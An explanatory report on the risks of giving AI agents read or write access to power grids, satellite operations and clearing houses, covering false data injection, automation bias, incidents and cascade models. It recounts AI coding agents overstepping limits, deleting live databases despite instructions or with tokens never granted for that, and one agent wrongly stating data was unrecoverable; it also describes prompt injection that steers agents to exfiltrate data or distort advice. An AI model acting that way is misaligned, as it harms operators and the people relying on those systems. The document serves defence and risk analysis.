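A request for data uses some of the target's processing time and network capacity. This has little effect on an office server, but some industrial controllers have small processors and communicate over slow lines designed for a fixed amount of traffic.

On a Modbus serial line that carries 9,600 bits per second, the largest read of holding registers, which returns 125 of them, takes about 0.3 seconds. The request is 8 bytes and the reply 255, and each byte takes 11 bits on the line, for a total of about 2,900 bits. The line can therefore carry about three such reads per second. If the control room already needs two per second, an agent that adds two more will delay the readings operators rely on. A filter that checks only function codes will let all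 these requests through, because each is a valid read.

Unexpected messages can also make equipment move or stop working. In its 2015 guide to industrial control security, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes accidents involving ping sweeps, which send a short message to every address on a network to find out which devices respond. During one sweep, a robotic arm about nine feet long swung 180 degrees, although its controller had been on standby. Another sweep made a control system at a chip factory hang, which destroyed $50,000 worth of silicon wafers. The people who ran these sweeps did not intend to change anything. An AI agent asked to list every device on a network might well use the same method.

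Reading can also change what other users receive. Under the DNP3 protocol, a substation computer keeps events, such as a breaker opening, in a queue until the recipient confirms receipt, then removes them. If an engineer lets an agent collect events over the control centre's own connection, the agent may confirm an event that the control centre has not yet received. A separate connection with its own event queue prevents this.

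### False data and injected instructions

Anyone who can influence what an agent reads may be able to influence what it does. The simplest way is to change the readings it receives. Grid operators check for bad readings with a state estimator, a program that compares measurements from across the network and flags inconsistencies. Suppose a meter shows 100 MW flowing into a substation, and meters on the two outgoing lines show 60 MW and 40 MW. If the first outgoing meter wrongly shows 80 MW, more power appears to leave than to enter, and the program flags the difference. If the incoming meter also reads 20 MW too high, the readings balance at 120 MW in and 120 MW out, and this check doesn't detect the error.

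Liu, Ning and Reiter proved in 2009 that a standard method of estimating a power grid's state can fail to detect false meter readings. If the false readings together match a possible state of the grid, the method's measure of error does not change. Producing such readings is much harder than falsifying one, because an attacker must know the network and control enough meters. The need for that knowledge is another reason to protect network diagrams.

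An AI agent that relies on the same measurements can reason correctly and still make a dangerous recommendation, because the measurements don't match the actual state of the grid. The Stuxnet malware, which researchers discovered in 2010, misled human operators in a similar way. It recorded normal readings at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant and replayed them while it damaged the centrifuges.

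Prompt injection places commands in documents that a language model reads. The model receives its operator's instructions and these documents as one sequence of text. Developers can mark where a document begins and train the model to ignore commands inside it, but the model may still follow them. With a database, by contrast, a program can send a customer's name separately from the command, so the database never executes the name.

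A read-only agent that follows an attacker's instructions can't open a breaker, but it may be able to send out data. In June 2025, researchers at Aim Security described a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's emails and files. An outsider could email instructions that caused the assistant to send confidential information to an outside server when the user later asked it a question. The user did not have to click on anything. Loading an image from the web counts as reading, but the web address in the request can carry data out. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said no customers were affected.

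An injected instruction can also distort the agent's advice. For example, the notes field of a maintenance request might contain an instruction to report no conflicts with other work. If the agent complies, the operator may approve two outages that should not overlap, even though the agent itself has changed nothing. An agent with access to several sectors could also carry an injected instruction from one to another.

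### When people carry out the agent's advice

A person or AI system has effective write access if it can cause changes through people or other systems that act on its output, without holding write permission. In the Treasury case, the colleague who obtained the spreadsheet had similarly indirect read access. This person had no account on the payment systems but could ask bureau staff to open any of them and show particular data. GAO could not get a complete list of what this person saw, because the activity did not produce logs linked to them. Similarly, if an operator enters whatever an AI agent recommends, the control system's log shows the operator's name rather than the agent's.

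Read-only access can cause harm even when no person acts on the agent's output. Suppose an agent has permission only to forecast tomorrow's electricity demand, and scheduling software uses its forecast to decide which power plants to start. An inventory of the agent's permissions shows no access to power plants, but a forecast 2,000 MW too low may leave several of them off. To find such connections, an engineer has to trace where the agent's output goes.

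When a person stands between the agent and the equipment, the protection depends on how often that person catches mistakes. Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system's output over other evidence, or to stop looking for other evidence. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested it in 1999 with 80 students who performed a simulated flight task. Some students had an automated aid that reported events and gave instructions. All had gauges, and the researchers told them the gauges were completely reliable. Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to report, while students without an aid missed 3% of the same events. When the aid gave a wrong instruction that the gauges contradicted, students followed it 65% of the time.

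Students in a simulator aren't trained control-room staff, so the exact percentages may not carry over, but training doesn't seem to remove the problem. In a 2023 experiment, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess 50 mammograms. The radiologists believed an AI system had suggested a category for each image, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions and made 12 of them wrong. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience chose the right category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right only 20% of the time and the most experienced 45%. Many experts therefore followed bad advice on images of a kind they could usually assess correctly. The experiment doesn't show how well they would have done without suggestions, so we can't use it to judge whether AI advice helps or harms overall.

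Suppose an agent gives a control room 100 recommendations a day and five are wrong. If operators followed wrong advice as often as the students did, they would carry out three of the five on average. Human approval would stop the other two, which is much less protection than people might expect from a system described as "advisory".

An AI agent with no write permission can still influence a safety decision if the operator has no time to question its answer. CISA and its partners advise that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. They recommend training operators to check AI output against other evidence, such as separate sensors or voltage readings, and warn that heavy reliance on AI can erode the manual skills operators need when the AI fails.

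### What read-only access does prevent

Read-only access is still a valuable safeguard. If the target system enforces it correctly, the agent cannot open a breaker, send a telecommand or release a payment on its own, even if it has a bad objective or follows an injected instruction. Someone who steals the agent's credential can read the data but has to find another way to operate the equipment.

Read-only access also limits the speed of mistakes. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 decisions an hour and one in 100 is wrong. With write access, it takes ten wrong actions an hour. If it can only recommend, and an operator can carry out 20 recommendations an hour, the operator will receive a wrong one about every five hours. Even if the operator follows every recommendation, colleagues have time to notice one bad result before the next. The operator can also reject a wrong recommendation before it leads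 to something hard to undo, such as a settled payment. These benefits disappear if other software acts on the agent's output automatically.

An agent with read-only access may copy a year of measurements in minutes, and the operator cannot undo the disclosure once someone has received them. The operator therefore needs separate limits on how much data the agent can copy, which sources it can combine and where it can send the results. An agent that reads confidential data and outside documents should not also have unrestricted internet access.

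An agent with read-only access can still overload or crash equipment with its queries. CISA and its partners prefer designs in which the operational network pushes selected data out to the AI system, so that the system needs no permanent connection into that network. The agent then sends no queries to the equipment, but the data may arrive later, and the operator has to protect another copy of it. A delay of a few minutes hardly matters for maintenance forecasts, but it may make the agent much less useful for advice during an emergency.

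Human approval is also least reliable in emergencies. Operators may be dealing with hundreds of alarms and have only minutes to act, so they are more likely to accept a plausible recommendation without checking it. They can decide in advance which recommendations to confirm with an independent measurement, and practise what to do when the agent is wrong or unavailable.

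## What write access makes possible

An agent with write permission can change a system without waiting for a person to act on its advice. Its mistakes take effect as fast as it can send commands, and the receiving system may accept every command. The harm depends on the size of each change, how fast the agent can repeat it, how many devices or accounts it reaches, whether anyone can undo it, and whether a separate safeguard can limit the damage.

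### Size, speed and reach

If an agent wrongly lowers a substation's voltage set-point by 1%, customers won't notice. If it repeats the mistake every minute, the voltage is almost 10% too low after ten minutes, while US utilities normally allow a deviation of only about 5%. Motors start to overheat and some equipment shuts down. If the agent's credential covers 200 substations, this happens across a whole city. A reviewer who considered only the size of one change would have rated the permission harmless.

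The faster an AI system acts, the more damage it can do before people notice a problem and stop it. Suppose staff take 15 minutes to stop a faulty payment agent. If it makes one wrong payment a minute, 15 go out, and staff can phone the recipients to ask for the money back. At 100 a second, 90,000 go out, which is too many to recover by phone.

An agent's actions can affect systems outside its permissions, because systems may have connections that nobody has listed. Thapa and colleagues use the term "consequence radius" for how far damage can spread. They recommend that operators limit this radius, the agent's authority and the agent's connections, and prepare a way to roll changes back.

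### Reversible and irreversible writes

The table ranks five writes from the easiest to undo to the hardest. The times are rough estimates for stylised systems.

| Write | How to undo it | Time needed | What stays lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move a voltage set-point | Send the old value again | Seconds to minutes | Usually little |
| Open a breaker | Close it remotely or on site | Minutes to hours | Whatever customers lost during the outage |
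| Settle a wrong payment | Ask the recipient to return it, or go to court | Hours to years | The money, if the recipient refuses or is insolvent |
| Overwrite a device's firmware (its built-in software) | Reload it on site or replace the device | Days to months | Remote control of the equipment until then |
| Lose a satellite | Build and launch another | Years | The satellite and its remaining service |

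Which changes are hardest to reverse depends partly on preparation. A utility with spare devices in its warehouse can recover from overwritten firmware in an afternoon, perhaps sooner than a bank can recover a payment. Even a set-point is hard to restore if nobody recorded the old value.

Whether deleted data can be recovered depends largely on where the copies are. In 2024, Google Cloud deleted the systems of a large Australian fund. The deletion also removed the fund's copy of its data in a second region, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024). A backup with another company saved the data. Replication protects against a broken disk, but it can also repeat a valid deletion in the copies, so at least one copy has to be kept where the credential that can delete the original cannot delete it.

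### Ukraine, December 2015

On 23 December 2015, intruders opened breakers at three regional electricity distribution companies in Ukraine and cut power to about 225,000 customers. CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* reports that the companies were attacked within 30 minutes of each other. The US government attributes the operation to Russian state actors. CyOTE (2025), a programme that analyses attacks on operational technology, reports that over 50 substations were affected.

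The Ukrainian power companies believe that the intruders had already obtained legitimate credentials. The intruders worked through the companies' own remote-access and control software, so the breakers received ordinary commands. Investigators also found malware, but *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) concludes that direct use of the control systems caused the outage and that the malware only helped to prepare the attack or delay recovery. The report was published by E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's centre for sharing security information, and SANS, a security training institute.

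Staff drove to the substations, switched equipment to manual and closed the breakers by hand. Power was back everywhere within three to six hours, according to SANS. The intruders had also corrupted the firmware of devices that connect substation equipment to the network, and wiped some of the companies' computers. That damage lasted much longer, and all three companies were still operating under constraints when CISA published its account two months later.

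E-ISAC and SANS rate the outage's national impact as low because it affected a small share of Ukraine's customers for a few hours. Recovery might have been slower elsewhere. SANS warns that utilities that rely more on automation may be unable to restore large parts of their systems by hand. An operator that gives an AI agent more of the daily switching should therefore keep enough trained staff to do that work without the agent.

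CISA's account is based on interviews with staff at six Ukrainian organisations. Its team could not examine the technical evidence independently, although many separate reports were consistent about the main events.

### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about 10% of trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012, its software bought and sold shares by mistake for about 45 minutes, and the company lost over $460 million. No AI or intruder was involved. The details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the US Securities and Exchange Commission's settlement order.

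Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller ones and was supposed to stop sending them to the market once the customer's order was filled. Before 1 August, a technician installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth, which still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Knight had moved the function that counted filled shares in 2005, so the old code no longer stopped when an order was filled. The new code reused a setting that had once activated the old code, and when the market opened that day, orders with that setting activated it again.

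The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It made about 1,500 trades a second, at roughly 100 shares each, and no single trade was remarkable. By the time Knight stopped the router, it had bought about $3.5 billion of shares that Knight didn't want and sold short (sold without owning) another $3.15 billion.

Knight could reverse its position only by making more trades, at prices its own orders had distorted. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for over half the trading and the price moved by more than 10%. Other investors received better or worse prices than they otherwise would have. The loss nearly bankrupted Knight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

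Knight had warnings and limits, but neither stopped the orders. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails about the error, which they generally didn't read because Knight had not designed such messages as alerts. The account that collected the unexplained shares had a $2 million limit, but going over it did not block further orders. The monitoring screen didn't display the limits or raise alarms, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

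Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, but this activated the old code there too and made matters worse. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Disconnecting the router would have stopped the losses from growing, even before anyone understood the cause.

The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million settlement in its first enforcement action under a 2010 rule on brokers' access to markets. The rule requires controls that block orders when they exceed preset financial limits or appear to be duplicates.

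### AI agents that damaged production systems

The best-known cases of AI agents causing such damage come from software companies, not from control rooms or clearing houses, and most involve deleted data. The damage required no attacker, because the agents used credentials that the target systems accepted.

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that a coding agent from Replit had deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives. He had told the agent to make no changes, but its credential still allowed them. The agent wrote that the data could not be recovered, but Lemkin restored it. Replit's chief executive apologised and said the company would separate test databases from live ones.

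The cause of an AWS interruption in December 2025 is disputed. The Financial Times reported that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro change a system that customers used, and that the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption lasted 13 hours, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, a summary of the newspaper's report. AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers who ran them, and nobody else had to approve the change, although a second approval was normally required.

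Amazon blames a misconfigured role and says any developer tool or manual action could have led to the same problem. It describes the event as extremely limited, affecting one service, which shows customers their cloud costs, in one of 39 regions. The Financial Times also reported a second outage involving another Amazon AI tool. Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false".

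Amazon's and the newspaper's explanations of the December deletion can both be right. The misconfigured role made the deletion possible, but it does not explain why the agent chose to delete the environment. We don't know whether an engineer with the same permissions would have made that choice. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems, which would help in either case.

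The PocketOS case of April 2026 is better documented because both the company and its cloud provider, Railway, published accounts. PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use for bookings and payments. Its founder, Crane, describes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* how the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database and backups with one request to Railway. The agent had been working in a test environment. It used a token that PocketOS had created to manage web domains but that could also delete live data. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

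Crane blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. Railway's interface had not asked for confirmation, and the backups were on the same storage volume as the live data, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*. Abdelwahab wrote in Railway's account that the agent found a long-lived token on disk and that the interface treated its request like one from any automated script. People who deleted data through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions by programs took effect immediately. Railway later recovered the database and extended the 48-hour delay to programs.

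PocketOS had not given the agent this token for deleting data, so the deletion was unauthorised even though the token was valid.

Two later cases rest on weaker evidence. In September 2026, a developer wrote on Reddit that an agent had deleted 48,218 live files in under two minutes. He had told it to work only on copies, but the folder of copies contained links to the originals, and the agent followed them when it cleaned up. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* reports that the post has since disappeared. In October, the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had erased the finished edit of a television season shortly after the production company gave it access to a server. Digital Trends' *A TV show’s entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* reports that the broadcaster blamed human factors and a failed backup but did not entirely rule out AI.

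Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents did damage without an attacker. Cyera sells security software for AI, so it has an interest in a high count, but many companies probably don't disclose such incidents, which could make the count too low. The figure doesn't show how often agents fail, because nobody knows how many tasks they completed without trouble.

### Protective layers behind the command

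Infrastructure often has something these software companies lacked: separate equipment that limits the damage regardless of who sent a command or why.

Protective relays on a grid measure current and voltage and open a breaker, often within a tenth of a second, when they detect a fault such as a short circuit. Other relays block a breaker from closing if the networks on either side are out of step, or disconnect some customers when the frequency falls too far. But relays generally don't stop anyone from opening a breaker on a healthy line, because this creates no fault to detect, so they would not have prevented the Ukrainian outage.

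Relays also depend on their settings. Thapa and colleagues describe a scenario in which an operator follows an unsafe recommendation from an AI assistant. The operator's action may alter protection settings and put more stress on neighbouring systems.

Power plants and other industrial sites use safety instrumented systems. These have their own sensors, controllers and shut-off devices, and they bring a process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a limit. For example, a steam turbine that normally turns 3,600 times a minute might have a trip system that cuts off the steam at 3,960, even if the main controller is still sending commands to increase it.

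Engineers estimate the benefit of the trip system by multiplying probabilities. Suppose bad commands would drive the turbine past its limit once every ten years, and the trip system fails one time in 100. A dangerous overspeed should then happen about once in 1,000 years. This assumes that the main controller and the trip system fail independently. If one agent can write to both, a single compromise of that agent can cause the overspeed and disable the trip, so the estimate no longer holds.

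In 2017, the security company FireEye reported that attackers had gained access to the safety controllers of an industrial plant. Some of the controllers detected a problem and shut the process down, which is how the owner discovered the intrusion.

A power plant's safety instrumented system protects the plant and the people in it, usually by stopping the turbine. It does not protect the electricity supply. If an agent sends bad commands to ten power plants and all ten shut down safely, the turbines are undamaged but the region may still lose power.

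Many satellites have a safe mode. When the onboard computer detects low power, overheating or a wrong orientation, it switches off non-essential equipment, turns the solar panels towards the sun and waits for instructions. This gives controllers time to recover from many bad commands. Safe mode may not stop a correctly formatted command to fire a thruster, and the fuel will already have been used by the time the satellite is in trouble.

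Safe mode can also fail because of an earlier write. Japan's space agency, JAXA, lost the X-ray satellite Hitomi in March 2016, less than six weeks after launch. The satellite began to spin because its computer had misjudged its orientation. It then entered safe mode and fired its thrusters to stop the spin, but the ground team had uploaded a wrong thruster setting four weeks earlier, so the satellite spun faster until parts of it broke off. Nobody had noticed the error because the satellite had not yet needed that setting.

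Payment systems can reject a payment above a set amount, or block an account once its payments reach a daily total. These limits catch an amount with an extra zero and cap the losses from a runaway program, provided they are enforced automatically. They don't catch a normal-sized payment to the wrong recipient.

### Commands that are valid one by one

Most of these layers examine one device, one measurement or one account at a time. An agent can stay within every limit and still cause harm by combining commands.

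Suppose three power lines, each able to carry 100 MW, supply a district that draws 150 MW. An agent may switch off any one of them for maintenance, since the other two would then carry 75 MW each. If it switches off two, the last line has to carry 150 MW, and its relay disconnects it before it overheats. The district loses power even though the agent had permission for both commands and the relay worked as designed.

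Payments that are each permitted can also add up to a cash shortage. Suppose a clearing house has $300 million in cash and has to pay out $150 million at one o'clock. At noon, an AI agent returns $5 million of excess collateral to each of 40 members. Every member is entitled to the money, and every payment is below the limit. But the payments total $200 million, so the clearing house has only $100 million left and is $50 million short.

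Several agents can produce such a combination without any of them making an obvious mistake. In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) point out that good behaviour by each component does not always produce a good result for the whole system. They describe a hypothetical smart grid in which AI agents trade electricity. The agents react to the market in similar ways, and this herding makes it volatile.

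A control can catch harmful combinations of commands only if it compares the commands with each other or with the state of the whole system. The SEC noted that Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving its router with those entering it. Such a control could have detected the fault without any information about the old code or the reused setting, because the router had received 212 orders and was sending out millions.

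Software can calculate how a switching command would affect the whole power grid before anyone carries it out. The calculation has to include commands that other people and agents have already sent, and it has to run before every command. The California ISO recalculates every five minutes, for example, which could be too late if an agent opened two lines within a minute.

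## How a failure in one sector reaches another

A blackout that begins with two badly timed switching commands stays inside the grid unless something outside needs the power and has no substitute for it. Electricity is only one of the things that infrastructures supply to each other. Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly (2001), in *Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies*, distinguished four kinds of dependency:

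- A physical dependency exists when one system needs a material product of another. A ground station needs electricity, for example.
- A cyber dependency exists when a system needs information that another one transmits. A grid control centre needs a telecoms network to reach its substations.
- A geographic dependency exists when two systems are so close together that one local event can damage both.
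- A logical dependency is any other link, usually through prices, contracts, laws or people's decisions. A power company needs cash to meet the rules of the market where it trades.

Two systems have a geographic dependency when one local event can disable both, even if neither relies on the other. A flood that stops both a substation and a data centre is a common-cause failure rather than a cascade. The remedy is to build the two farther apart, whereas extra batteries in the data centre's basement wouldn't help because they would flood too.

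Logical dependencies are the easiest to miss. The Center for Infrastructure Protection & Homeland Security (2016) observed that most analyses concentrate on physical and cyber links and, to a lesser extent, geographic ones. An engineer who follows a cable from a substation to a data centre may never see the contract that requires the power company to post collateral.

### Links among the three sectors

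The grid, satellite operations and clearing depend on each other in both directions, though some of the links are much slower than others.

| From | To | What the second needs from the first | Kind | What delays the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | Ground station | Electricity | Physical | Batteries and generator fuel |
| Grid | Clearing house | Electricity | Physical | Batteries, fuel, a second data centre |
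| Grid | Clearing house | Fairly stable power prices | Logical | Members' cash and collateral |
| Satellites and their ground stations | Grid | Time signals, weather data, contact with remote substations | Cyber | Local clocks, other communication routes |
| Satellites and their ground stations | Clearing house | Time signals for the trading venues that send it trades | Cyber | Local clocks |
| Clearing house | Grid | Payments and returned collateral | Logical | Power companies' cash and credit |
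| Clearing house | Ground station | Payments from customers and to suppliers | Logical | Cash, often enough for weeks |

Power grids and financial traders both use the time broadcast by navigation satellites such as GPS. Some grid instruments use it to compare the alternating voltage at distant substations at the same instant. A 60-hertz wave goes through 360 degrees in about 16.7 milliseconds, so a clock that is wrong by one millisecond shifts a reading by about 22 degrees, which could make a normal power flow look dangerous. Traders use satellite time to record the order of events, and European rules require high-frequency traders to keep their clocks within 100 microseconds of universal time.

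Most protective relays rely on local measurements, so losing the GPS time signal would not normally cause a blackout by itself. Receivers get the signal directly from the satellites, and GPS's own control stations send the satellites corrections, typically once a day. A failure at an unrelated ground station, such as one run by an imaging company, therefore does not affect the time signal that grids use.

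Power companies are linked to clearing houses by margin, the collateral that a clearing house demands to cover possible losses on a trade. Suppose a power company has sold 500,000 megawatt-hours of next winter's output through futures, which are contracts at a price fixed today. If the market price rises by $8 per megawatt-hour each day, the company has to pay $4 million in margin every day. It will recover the money when it sells the electricity in winter, but if it has $12 million in cash, it will run out in three days. After that it has to borrow or give up the contracts, perhaps just when it needs to buy fuel. If it defaults, the loss falls on the bank or broker that clears its trades and possibly on the clearing house.

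A fault that shuts down several large power plants can strain a clearing house that never loses power itself. A failure can also spread in the other direction. If the clearing house cannot pay out on time, a power company that was counting on the money may be unable to pay its suppliers.

All three sectors also need telecoms. *A Survey of Interdependency Models for Critical Infrastructure Networks* (2017) describes how telecoms and the power grid depend on each other: routers and cell towers need electricity from the grid, and the systems that control power stations and substations need the communication network to receive commands. An AI agent with access to several sectors would add another cyber dependency.

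### Buffer time

Buffer time is how long a system keeps working after losing something it depends on. A failure in one system spreads to a dependent system only if it lasts longer than the dependent system's buffer time.

In a hypothetical region, the telecoms network has 8 hours of backup power, a ground station has 48 hours and a clearing house's data centre has 72 hours. A 10-hour blackout stops only the telecoms network, for the last two hours. A 60-hour blackout also stops the ground station, and an 80-hour blackout stops all three.

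This calculation considers only electricity. The ground station also needs telecoms to pass on its data, so its customers may lose service long before its fuel runs out. For each service a system needs, an engineer can add the buffer time for that service to the hour when it fails. The earliest result is when the system stops being useful. For the ground station, power fails at hour 0 and the fuel lasts until hour 48. Telecoms fails at hour 8. If customers can wait 12 hours for stored data, they lose service at hour 20, even though the station has fuel for another 28 hours. In the 10-hour blackout, telecoms is down for only two hours, so customers are unaffected.

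Losing telecoms can also prolong the blackout. Suppose the control centre could restore power in 10 hours by remote switching, but loses contact with its substations at hour 8. If the remaining two hours of work take 45 hours because crews have to drive to the substations, the blackout lasts 53 hours and the ground station loses power too. Two more hours of battery power for the telecoms network would have prevented this.

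Buffers take time to refill, so even a short second blackout may disrupt telecoms if it begins before the batteries have recharged. Buffer time also depends on how much error the user can tolerate. A clock that loses its satellite signal keeps running but slowly drifts. If it drifts by 2 microseconds an hour, a trader allowed an error of 100 microseconds can go 50 hours without the signal, while a grid instrument that tolerates only 20 microseconds can go 10.

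Backup power requirements vary widely. After Hurricane Katrina, the US Federal Communications Commission adopted a rule in 2007 requiring 8 hours of backup power at cell sites and 24 hours at central telephone offices, but it never took effect. California later ordered mobile operators to provide 72 hours in areas with a high risk of wildfire. Elsewhere, a cell site may have less than the 8 hours in the example.

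The 2012 international principles for clearing and settlement systems specify how fast a system should recover, but not how long its backup fuel should last. Critical computer systems should be able to resume within two hours of a disruption and complete settlement by the end of the day. In practice this calls for a second data centre far enough away that the same blackout doesn't reach it. North American grid operators must also be able to move to backup control facilities within two hours. Backup time for commercial ground stations seems to depend mostly on the contract.

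### A model of two networks that need each other

The buffer rule shows whether one failure crosses one link. It doesn't show what happens when thousands of sites in two networks depend on each other and failures go back and forth. Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, built a simple mathematical model of this, which *Nature* published in 2010. It works as follows:

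1. Create two networks, A and B, with the same number of nodes. A node in A might stand for a power station and a node in B for a computer that controls it. Within each network, link the nodes at random.
2. Pair each node in A with one node in B. Each of the two works only while its partner works.
3. Remove a random share of the nodes in A. Their partners in B fail as well.
4. With these nodes gone, each network breaks into separate clusters. Only the largest cluster keeps working, and every node outside it fails.
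5. Each of these failures stops a partner in the other network, which may break that network up further. Repeat until no more nodes fail.

A node survives only if it belongs to the largest cluster in its own network and its partner belongs to the largest cluster in the other. Let *p* be the share of nodes left after the initial removal, *k* the average number of links per node, and *S* the share still working at the end. The number of links from a node to working nodes is random, with an average of *kS*, so the chance that it has none is e^(−*kS*). The node needs at least one such link in its own network, and its partner needs at least one in the other. This gives

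*S* = *p*(1 − e^(−*kS*))².

For a single network the formula is the same without the square. Solving both for four links per node gives these results:

| Nodes left after the initial failure | Still working at the end: single network | Still working at the end: two dependent networks |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 65% | 56% |
| 65% | 59% | 46% |
| 62% | 55% | 37% |
| 61% | 54% | None |
| 30% | 9% | None |
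| 25% | None | None |

The dependent pair collapses when *p*, the fraction of nodes remaining, falls below about 2.46/*k*, where *k* is the average number of links per node. The threshold for a single network is 1/*k*. With four links per node, the thresholds are 61% and 25%, so the pair can lose only 39% of its nodes before the last large cluster disappears, while a single network can lose almost three quarters.

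The pair also fails much more suddenly. As the initial failure gets larger, the working part of a single network shrinks gradually to nothing. In the pair, about 31% of the nodes still work at the threshold, and a slightly larger initial failure leaves none. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (Havlin, Araújo and colleagues, 2010), a review of this research, describes simulations just below the threshold with 128,000 nodes in each network. The number of working nodes stayed almost level for many rounds, which could be mistaken for the end of the cascade, and then dropped to zero.

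Adding networks makes the system more fragile. *Robustness of a Tree-like Network of Interdependent Networks* (Gao, Buldyrev and Havlin, 2011) showed that for *n* fully dependent networks, the square in the formula becomes the power *n*. With three networks and four links per node, the threshold rises to 77%, so an initial loss of 23% is enough to destroy all three.

Hubs, which are nodes with very many links, help a single network survive random failures because they hold it together and are seldom hit. The model reverses this result for a dependent pair of networks. A hub's partner there may have only one or two links, and the hub fails as soon as its partner loses them. For a given average number of links, Buldyrev and colleagues found that networks whose links were more unevenly distributed were more vulnerable.

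### Partial dependence

Few real networks depend on each other completely. A telephone exchange with a backup generator, for example, doesn't fail the moment the local substation does. *Interdependent networks* (Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin, 2010) therefore models two networks in which only some nodes depend on the other network. When the share of dependent nodes is small enough, the networks decline gradually instead of collapsing suddenly, although failures still pass back and forth between them.

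*Percolation of a general network of networks* (Gao, Buldyrev and colleagues, 2013) gives formulas for how dependence between networks affects the size of the failure they can withstand. Its model removes the same share of nodes from both networks in the initial failure, so the thresholds are higher than in the original model. With four links per node and full dependence, both networks collapse if fewer than 78% of the nodes in each are left after the initial failure. The threshold falls to 50% if half the nodes depend on the other network, and to 33% if a quarter do. The collapse changes from abrupt to gradual when the share of dependent nodes falls to half.

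Havlin and colleagues give emergency power supplies as an example of what makes a node independent, which implies that a site with backup power stays independent only for its buffer time. In the first hour of a blackout, most telecoms sites run on batteries and few depend on the grid. By the tenth hour many batteries are empty, and the share of dependent sites may have passed one half. A pair of networks that would have declined gradually early in the blackout could then collapse abruptly. This is an extrapolation, because the models don't include time, but it suggests that average backup time is a poor measure of safety, since sites that all have exactly 8 hours of backup would all become dependent at once.

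Weak dependence may help less in geographic networks, where most links join neighbours. *The extreme vulnerability of interdependent spatially embedded networks* (2012) examines two square grids of nodes and finds an abrupt collapse for any degree of dependence above zero. A single square grid needs 59% of its nodes to stay connected, and a fully dependent pair needs 83%. Power lines and cables also form geographic networks, though less regular ones than a square grid, so backup power at half the sites may not be enough to prevent a sudden collapse.

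### Links that spread the load

A connection between two networks can also relieve them of load. *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht, 2011) studies this with a sandpile model, in which grains of sand, standing for electrical load, fall on random nodes. When a node holds more grains than it has links, it topples and passes one grain along each link, which may make its neighbours topple too. A small share of the grains disappears on the way, so the networks don't fill up.

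A few links between two networks let each pass some of its excess load to the other. In simulations by Brummitt and colleagues, raising the share of nodes with an outside link from 0.05% to 7.5% cut the chance of a cascade covering more than half of one network by 70%. Adding more links raised the chance again, because each network received more of the other's overloads and the two together could hold more load to feed a cascade. The level of connection that best prevented large cascades also made small ones more frequent.

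The number of links that best protects one network isn't necessarily best for the other network or for the system as a whole. Brummitt and colleagues found that extra links made larger cascades possible across the system, even while they protected each network. If cascades begin more often in one network than in the other, only one of them can have the number of links that protects it best.

These results are consistent with those of Buldyrev and colleagues because links do different things in the two models. In the sandpile model, a link carries load away from an overloaded node, as a power line between two neighbouring grids can. In Buldyrev's model, a link means that one node depends on another, so losing the partner is always harmful. The sandpile result therefore supports building some lines between grids, but not making a ground station more dependent on the grid, since the station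 can't take any of the grid's load.

### How failures spread in a real grid

Electrical engineers object, more basically, that a node in Buldyrev's model fails only when it loses its partner or its connection to the largest cluster, while a line in a grid can also fail because it overloads, as in the earlier example of the district with three power lines. The laws of physics determine which line overloads next, and it can be far from the one that just failed. *Cascading Power Outages Propagate Locally in an Influence Graph* (Hines, Dobson and Rezaei, 2015) cites a 1996 blackout in the western United States in which the sequence of failures jumped hundreds of kilometres several times.

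In *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?* (2010), Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack tested how well a power grid's layout alone predicts the damage from a failure. They simulated failures in 40 areas of the eastern US grid and compared two measures of damage. The first was the share of generators that an average node could no longer reach, which depends only on the network's layout. The second was the size of the blackout in a model that calculated power flows. The correlation between the two was only 0.48, and for random failures it was 0.21. Many failures that cut off less than 10% of the generators led to very large blackouts.

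The physics of a power grid can also prevent a cascade. Operators design grids to withstand the loss of any single component. In the 2015 study, Hines and colleagues simulated every possible pair of outages in a model of the Polish grid with 2,896 lines and transformers. Only 3,170 of the 4,191,960 pairs, or about one in 1,300, caused any further outage. Once a cascade had begun, however, further outages became much more likely.

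Most components in the simulation caused no further outages, but a few caused many. In an example with nine lines, losing one line led to an average of 3.8 further outages, while no other line caused more than one. Hines and colleagues used such simulations to map which outages tend to follow which. Their map looks nothing like the map of the power lines, but engineers can use it to decide which components to strengthen first.

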